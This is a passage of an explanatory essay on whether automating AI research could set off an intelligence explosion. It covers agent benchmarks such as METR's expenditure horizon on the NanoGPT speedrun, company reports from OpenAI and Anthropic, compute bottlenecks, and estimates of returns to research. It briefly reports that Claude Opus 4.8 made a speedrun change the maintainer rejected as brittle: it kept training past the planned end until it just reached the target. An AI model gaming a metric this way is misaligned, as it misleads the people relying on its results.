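| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance of the results | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The scores for rigor may be too generous, because AI systems assigned them, and in the shadow evaluations AI reviewers had mostly given a "weak reject" to work that experts rejected outright. People also chose the general directions, set the budgets, and had to sort through the output to find anything that deserved attention. The agents often picked familiar topics or slightly altered an existing test. One would expect this kind of output from nearly a thousand agents if judgment were still scarce even though labor no longer was.

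### Projects with a score

Agents look far more capable in a project that Anthropic gave to nine copies of Claude. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model that makes mistakes as its teacher. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 75 percent closes 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

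Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But the agents closed almost the whole gap on the problem as Anthropic had set it. The 52-fold speedup of a small training program in another Anthropic test also came from a task with a clear score.

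Agents don't always succeed at research tasks, even when their work is scored. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did about half as well as professionals at fine-tuning small models. But the agents were limited to ten hours on a single H100 chip and the professionals weren't, so the difference reflects resources as well as skill.

More computing power only partly closes that gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave agents 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to rediscover a training method they had never seen. According to press reports, they achieved at most about 35 percent of the human method's improvement. That is a real contribution, but a company relying on these agents would have missed most of the gain.

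### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent with a reliable way to score its changes can make progress even if nearly all of them fail. Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on a small language model's training code. It tried roughly 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped made training about 11 percent more efficient in total. The other 97 percent took a few minutes of computing each and did no lasting harm, because the agent could tell from the score that they were useless.

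A score also stops mistakes from piling up. Suppose a project requires ten decisions, each depending on the ones before, and an agent makes each correctly 80 percent of the time. If nothing reveals its mistakes, it has an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right. If a test reveals each mistake immediately and the agent gets one more try, the same level of skill gives it a 96 percent chance of getting each decision right and a 66 percent chance of getting all ten right.

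In an open-ended project, the agent has to build its own test and may build a bad one. This is roughly what happened in the shadow evaluations, where agents dropped promising ideas after trying them on data that could not show whether they worked. Reviews were a poor replacement for a score because the agent could learn from them what was wrong, but not which of many possible changes would help.

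How much this limits the automation of AI research depends on how much of the research can be scored cheaply and reliably. METR expects many improvements to the later stages of training, and to running finished models, to be cheap to check. By contrast, the value of a new method for pretraining a leading model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing. Agents can search for methods that do well in small trial runs, but people still have to decide which results to trust.

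### Quick gains that flatten out

Even where there is a good score, agents tend to make their gains early. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent is like a robot that picks very fast but can't reach above a certain height, while people pick slowly but can reach all the apples.

For example, suppose a robot picks 50 apples an hour but can reach only 100 of the 1,000 on a tree, while a person picks 10 an hour from any height. After two hours the robot has 100 apples and the person has 20. The person catches up after ten hours and has 500 after fifty, when the robot still has 100. A second robot would add nothing to that total, while a second person would double the human harvest.

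If the robot and people both cost $100 an hour, the robot is the better buy for any budget below $1,000. It makes sense to run the robot for two hours and then switch to people. The first 100 apples then cost $200 instead of $1,000, and people pick the rest at their usual pace.

If the model is right, agents will gain more from work that only people have optimized than from work that other agents have already optimized, and a better agent will bring a jump in progress followed by another plateau. A new robot that can reach 150 apples would pick the extra 50 in an hour and then stop too. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty's loose reading of the evidence was that, before getting stuck, agents could advance well-studied optimization problems about as much as a month of professional effort would.

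Under the apple-picking model, progress can still look gradual from outside, because companies release new models every few months, people use agents as assistants as well as letting them work alone, and a human discovery can open up new problems that are easy enough for an agent. Forecasters who expect fast progress can therefore accept the model if they also think that each new generation of agents can solve much harder problems than the last.

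METR (2026) turned the idea into a measure called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, counting the costs of both experiments and labor. In the example above it is $1,000, so the agent is better value on a smaller budget and the person on a larger one.

METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive records. The contest resembles real pretraining research on a tiny scale, and some of its results are used elsewhere. For example, the Muon optimizer, which cut the training time by 21 percent, came out of the contest and has since been used to train several very large models.

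METR (2026) had noted in April that AI systems were credited on four recent records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of them. One came from replacing slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 percent, and the other from merging two operations on the chip, for about 0.9 percent. Both are standard tricks that would work on many programs.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The two had spent about 140 hours on improvements totaling 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and settled on 16 hours per 1 percent, which comes to about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

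METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026 and gave each one 32 H100 chips, five days and a budget of up to $10,000. A person with that budget could expect an improvement of about 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but training times vary a little from run to run, and their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

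Each doubling of the budget brought the newer models roughly the same further gain, whereas it roughly doubled human gains over this range. An agent that starts ahead will therefore eventually fall behind.

Some of the gains were also worth less than the percentages suggest. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the contributions from the two best models were good enough to include. He rejected one of Opus 4.8's changes, which kept training past the planned end until the model just reached the target, as a brittle optimization. He liked another, which compressed the training schedule and devoted more of it to the last stage. Many of the ideas were not very original, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…*

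METR acknowledges that the estimate of human cost is weak. The estimate leaves out the time people spent thinking about the contest in general and the work behind the published ideas they borrowed. If 1 percent actually costs $5,000, an agent whose progress has leveled off at about 1.3 percent has an expenditure horizon of around $6,600 instead of $3,300, but its contribution to the speedrun is still 1.3 percent. The dollar figure is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that these agents, working alone, added about as much as one or two typical human records.

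The agents' setup was also wasteful. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks better software could reduce this a good deal. That would bring the early gains sooner, but METR doubts it would raise the level at which gains flatten out. The starting point may also have put the agents at a disadvantage, because earlier agents had already found some of the easy improvements.

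A steady rise in that level would count against the skeptics. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an expenditure horizon of zero. Less than a year later, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had horizons in the thousands of dollars, and their developers have since released stronger models. If an agent's gains no longer flatten out before human gains do, the two curves will not cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR points out that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

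### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own work

Tests by outsiders use small models and invented or borrowed problems. AI companies can observe agents doing the research that matters to them, though they also choose what to publish.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

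According to the same report, over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended research often has an uncertain outcome, so the published rates probably describe the more clear-cut part of the work.

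OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July. Naam thought the same data showed performance on real research tasks was close to flat. Naam's reading became harder to defend on November 18, when OpenAI published an update, also called *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, agents' estimated rate of completing tasks on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

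Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). The effect could be large because success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines the rates in OpenAI's update with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories are broader than others.

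| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, and nothing else. The overall success rate would be 52 percent. If they learn from experience and make monitoring 80 percent of what they delegate, the rate would rise to 68 percent even if the agents don't improve. Changes in the mix of tasks could also bias the rate downward, since OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

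In the table, agents did better at analysis than at writing serving code, a demanding kind of engineering. This fits poorly with the expectation that AI will master all of engineering before it makes progress on other work. One possible reason for the result is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system and work without fail, while an analysis can be useful despite small faults.

OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents worth using. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of a person's work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. (OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models.) But heavy use doesn't show how much the agents speed up research, for the same reasons that uplift surveys are hard to interpret.

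OpenAI also asked who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the November update, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

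Those accounts are a few people's recollections, but they describe a change within about two months in the part of research that skeptics consider safest from automation. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents still lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that people had to check closely before scaling it up.

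Anthropic's index, which put the share of work that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August, measures something different from OpenAI's figures. It counts work that a person supervises and approves, so it is a poor guide to how often Claude would succeed alone. Anthropic used its own models as raters. If they consistently overrate Claude's work, the 26 percent figure will be too high, but the rise from under 1 percent in February could still be real. A change in how thoroughly employees recorded their work with Claude would be harder to correct for.

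Neither company has let outsiders repeat these measurements on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports results from November 17 for a related test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

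## Experiments need computing power

An AI system that could carry out a whole research project well would still need chips to run its experiments. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so they have to train a model with the change to find out. If a company has enough chips for only a limited number of tests, a million AI researchers could end up waiting for the same machines that a thousand human researchers would.

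The cost of a test depends mostly on its scale. The small experiments that Wang and colleagues ran averaged about 65 chip-hours each, which would cost $130 at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A test at one percent of that scale would take roughly 1 to 4 million chip-hours and cost between $2 million and $8 million at the same rate.

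### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of this went to final training runs. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, so development work other than final runs made up about two thirds of its total compute spending. These figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter of the year.

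Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, so the small share going to final runs doesn't seem to depend on a huge budget.

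The rest of the money paid for experiments, as well as for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because people wait between runs or have to fix failed jobs. AI agents could reduce this idle time. If they kept a company's research chips busy 60 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, the company could run 1.5 times as many experiments with the same chips.

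Even forecasters who expect AI to take over research think experiments will need a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that once AI does the research, the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to run the AI researchers.

### How far labor can replace compute

Researchers can use more labor to save compute, for example by thinking harder about which test to run, stopping a failing run early, or rewriting code to run faster. The elasticity of substitution measures how far labor can replace compute, just as it does for code and other research work.

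Economists build this elasticity into a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Let K be compute, L be labor (human or AI) and Y be research output, each scaled so that today's level is 1. If compute and labor have equal weights, the formula is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs, so economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Ten times the labor with the same compute then gives Y = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so ten times the labor gives about 3.2.

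| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is below 1, the two are complements and a fixed supply of compute limits output, whereas above 1 they are substitutes and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. With ten times the labor, output differs modestly between an elasticity of 0.7 and an elasticity of 1, but with a thousand times the labor, it differs by a factor of seven.

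The ceilings also depend on giving compute and researchers equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight of two thirds for compute. With that weight, the ceiling would fall from 5 to 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 32 to 7.6 at 0.83.

Holding compute fixed is the right test for a software intelligence explosion, but AI companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If compute is a tight bottleneck, research can still speed up as new chips arrive, but AI labor will add little to that speedup.

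Some models of the feedback loop leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only the replacement of human labor by AI labor, though it acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labor and so hold progress back.

### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The method assumes that each company does its research as cheaply as it can, and so uses more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee,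 the elasticity is 2.

The baseline estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to labor, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes.

But research on larger models may need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could also run more of these experiments.

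A hypothetical example shows how the same spending can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by quadrupling its compute per researcher. The price of labor relative to compute has doubled and compute per researcher has doubled twice, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown tenfold. An experiment of that size costs five times as much as before, and the company can run 60 percent fewer of them per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 0.57.

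The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments near the size of the leading models. Adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate a great deal. Whitfill and Wu point out that this shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure, so the result favors the view that researchers need experiments near the size of the leading models.

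However, the data are too weak to rely on this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company, a ratio they took from a report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. This means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the near-perfect fit.

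Even for OpenAI in 2024, the ratio may not measure what it seems to. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI separated "research" from "training", and it estimates that final runs cost only about a sixth of the $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training. A wrong ratio would distort the results only if the ratio had changed over time. The other data have problems too, since the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

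### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale, which is a different reason to think that researchers need large experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

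For small models, all the algorithmic advances that one study measured or took from other studies add up to less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, compared with a gain of thousands of times for the largest models of 2023. In a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient. Hardware improved more, by about 32-fold over ten years.

Some of what people measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when compared with a simpler Transformer.

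Good methods are also harder to find when their benefits appear only at large scale. Suppose one change cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at every scale. Another is only 0.9 times as efficient as the old method on a small model, but that ratio rises 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10,000 times the compute of the first test, the second change is 4.6 times as efficient as the old method. A team that tested both changes only on a small model would wrongly choose the first.

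If most future advances are like the second change, AI researchers could discover better methods but still have to wait for the compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect.

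A good reply is that companies expected each generation of models to use far more compute than the last, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute had stopped growing, researchers would have looked for different methods and might have found them. The NanoGPT speedrun supports this reply, because contestants working at a fixed, small scale cut training time more than twentyfold in about two years. The comparison is generous, though, because the contest rewards using the chips more efficiently as well as better learning methods, and contestants could borrow ideas from published research.

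The study's method also weakens the pessimistic reading. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by testing tiny models of several sizes and following the trend. In the made-up example, a second test at ten times the scale would have raised the better change from 0.9 to 1.35 and revealed its promise. But they already knew which design had won. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, and they cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

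### Davidson's replies

Skeptics have borrowed estimates of the elasticity of substitution from other parts of the economy because they lack a reliable one for AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which implies that unlimited AI labor could make algorithmic progress only five or six times as fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson says that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply maximum speedups of roughly 2 to 100 times.

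Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also account for adding workers but not for making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms gradually reorganize to use abundant labor. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganize in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but the right figure for AI research remains unknown.

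Davidson argues more specifically that researchers could run smaller experiments. A company that can learn from runs at a thousandth of full size can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full run. Some results from small runs do carry over to large ones, as the Muon optimizer did. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second version, but they show that a fixed gain of this kind speeds up research only once and leaves the elasticity unchanged. To keep relieving the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

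AI systems might also have better research taste, meaning that they choose and design experiments better. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The gain from better choices is also limited. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement today, perfect choices would produce ten times as many improvements from the same compute. Further gains would require experiments that use less compute or lead to more valuable improvements.

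When better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability with the same chips. Davidson thinks this "completely pulls the rug out" from the skeptics' argument, because the number of experiments would grow along with the number of AI researchers. But his reply holds only if the experiments that matter are the ones that train models to a given capability. If a method's benefit depends on how much compute a run uses, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, then testing it at 10²⁵ operations still takes that many operations, however efficient the algorithm.

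Davidson's strongest argument is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer frontier-sized experiments are possible than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year for training compute and about 3.3-fold for the total capacity of AI chips. If those rates held for ten years, the number of possible frontier-sized runs would fall by a factor of 7 to 64. Algorithmic progress has shown no matching slowdown. Compute per researcher has also changed enormously, since staff at leading companies has recently grown only two- to threefold a year.

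This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, because at that elasticity extra staff could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because staff numbers were growing quickly throughout. And if growing compute produced part of the measured algorithmic progress, the discovery of new methods could have slowed even though the trend stayed steady.

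Davidson adds that AI can keep improving as long as one route to better AI avoids the bottleneck. Companies can, for instance, improve the software around a model without training a new one. But the gains from such routes may run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at half the speed its chip allows, so it can at most double its speed.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, mainly from listing what abundant researchers could do and asking AI researchers about it, so this is a judgment rather than a measurement. He also suggests that where the value falls in this range matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That looks optimistic under his own formula, in which 1,000 times the labor makes research 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83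 and 32 times as fast at 1. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

A compute bottleneck has to be much tighter to keep timelines from shortening than to prevent an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, a milestone that requires 10,000 times today's effective compute is 3.7 years away without automation. If AI labor made algorithmic progress five times as fast, which is about the maximum speedup at an elasticity of 0.7, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, where the maximum speedup is twofold, it would fall to 2.6 years. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent runaway progress and still allow much shorter timelines, if AI takes over the research early enough.

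### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Some teams might get ten times the usual compute, others ten times the usual labor, and others both. If extra labor helped only the teams that also had extra compute, labor and compute would be strong complements.

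Such a trial would be expensive, so one suggestion is to use AI agents in place of some of the human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably reveal more about the relative importance of labor and compute than about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling labor while holding compute fixed would raise output 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2. No manager could reliably tell these apart. With ten times the labor, the increases are further apart, at 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold. A company could test an increase that large more easily with agents than with people, because it can give a team ten or a hundred times as many agents. But agents differ from human researchers, so a poor result could mean either that compute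 is scarce or that the agents have run out of good ideas.

A trial at one model size would also leave Whitfill and Wu's main question open. To answer it, researchers would have to repeat the trial with larger and larger models and see whether a useful discovery takes more compute each time. They could also take many changes that helped small models and test all of them at larger scales, including those that looked unpromising, to measure how often small-scale tests identify the right methods.

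Another useful experiment would be to train models with old methods on new data, and with new methods on old data, because researchers disagree about how much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, but the claimed gain from the study's own new dataset was tenfold. If data turn out to matter most, the number of architecture experiments a company can run would be a poor guide to its rate of progress. Outsiders could do much of this work with small models, but only a few companies have enough chips to repeat it with models close to the size of the leading ones.

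## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, AI researchers would probably find each improvement harder to make than the last. Researchers tend to find the easy gains first, and those gains can't be repeated. A team that has removed the duplicated text from its training data, for instance, can't benefit from removing it again. AI progress can keep accelerating by itself only if better AI adds to research effort faster than improvements become harder to find.

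### Diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) documented diminishing returns to research in fields from farming to drug development. In its best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Garicano and Imas think this makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

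But ideas can get harder to find without stopping the loop. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings of research effort, and over those four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the result. If chips had done their own research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns. (The effort figure covers equipment as well as people, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, so five is too high for labor alone.)

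### Returns to research

Economists summarize this comparison in one number, the returns to research, or r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The usual analysis starts from a system that can handle the whole cycle of AI development by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats such a system as the possible trigger for a runaway loop. If the system becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it doing research.

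Suppose AI does all the research at a company and needs 12 months to do as much research as the company has done so far. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the AI researchers benefit from their discoveries only at the end of each doubling of cumulative research.

| r | Gain in efficiency from each doubling of research | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
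| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. When r is 1, the number of AI researchers also doubles, so the pace stays the same. When r is 1.5, the workforce grows faster than the amount of research required, and progress speeds up. When r is 0.5, the workforce grows more slowly than the amount of research required, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work and keeps improving.

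Researchers have estimated r by comparing past gains in software with the growth in research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for computer chess in 2024. Three pairs of researchers published estimates in 2025: Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects their results.

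| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also studied a third area of AI, and their central values for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9. The widest of the three intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

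The data behind the estimates are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighboring field whose work helped. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If that growth produced some of the gains that researchers credit to better methods, r would be lower than estimated in a loop with fixed hardware. Finally, the estimates measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently the models run once trained.

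Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better software for letting a model use tools. They also treat a smarter AI only as a larger number of researchers, although a brilliant researcher may make progress that no number of mediocre ones could. Together, the estimates slightly favor acceleration over fading, but they are not conclusive.

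### The condition while people still do part of the work

The rule that r must exceed 1 applies once AI supplies all the research labor. Cunningham and colleagues derived a more general condition in September 2026. They combined human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and traced how a small efficiency gain feeds back through the loop.

Efficiency grows faster over time only if a 1 percent higher level of efficiency leads to more than 1 percent more new improvement per month. It can do this in two ways. Past discoveries directly affect how much researchers can find next, and the elasticity for this effect is a. Past discoveries also make AI more capable, which adds to research effort, which produces more improvements. This second path has three elasticities:

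- c is the response of AI capability to efficiency.
- e is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- b is the response of new improvements to research effort.

Elasticities along a path multiply, and separate paths add up, so the condition is

a + b × e × c > 1

Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives

b / (1 − a) × e × c > 1

The strength of the loop is the product of r, e and c. If past discoveries give a = 0.4 and research effort gives b = 0.6, then the first factor, r, is 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. If AI does all the work and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, e × c equals 1 and the condition for the loop to sustain itself reduces to r > 1.

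If the product is above 1, progress accelerates on its own. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and below 1 it slows unless outside inputs keep growing.

### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They set c to 6.5, based on the relationship between models' training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At that value, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 of an ECI point, so a full point takes a gain of about 15 percent.

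They had almost no direct evidence about e, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, the product exceeds 1 only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. An efficiency gain of about 15 percent raises the ECI by one point, and research effort must then rise by about 15 percent to keep improvements coming at the same rate. The loop sustains itself if the extra ECI point adds at least that much effort. Anthropic would meet the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

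For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated in a survey, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That would make the strength of the loop about 0.56.

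Even 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold self-report came from people using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also covers only people's productivity, while research effort includes experiments too. If researchers' pay is a third of the cost of research, making them four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per ECI point.

However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the value of each point has probably risen. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither early model could do useful research. If the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

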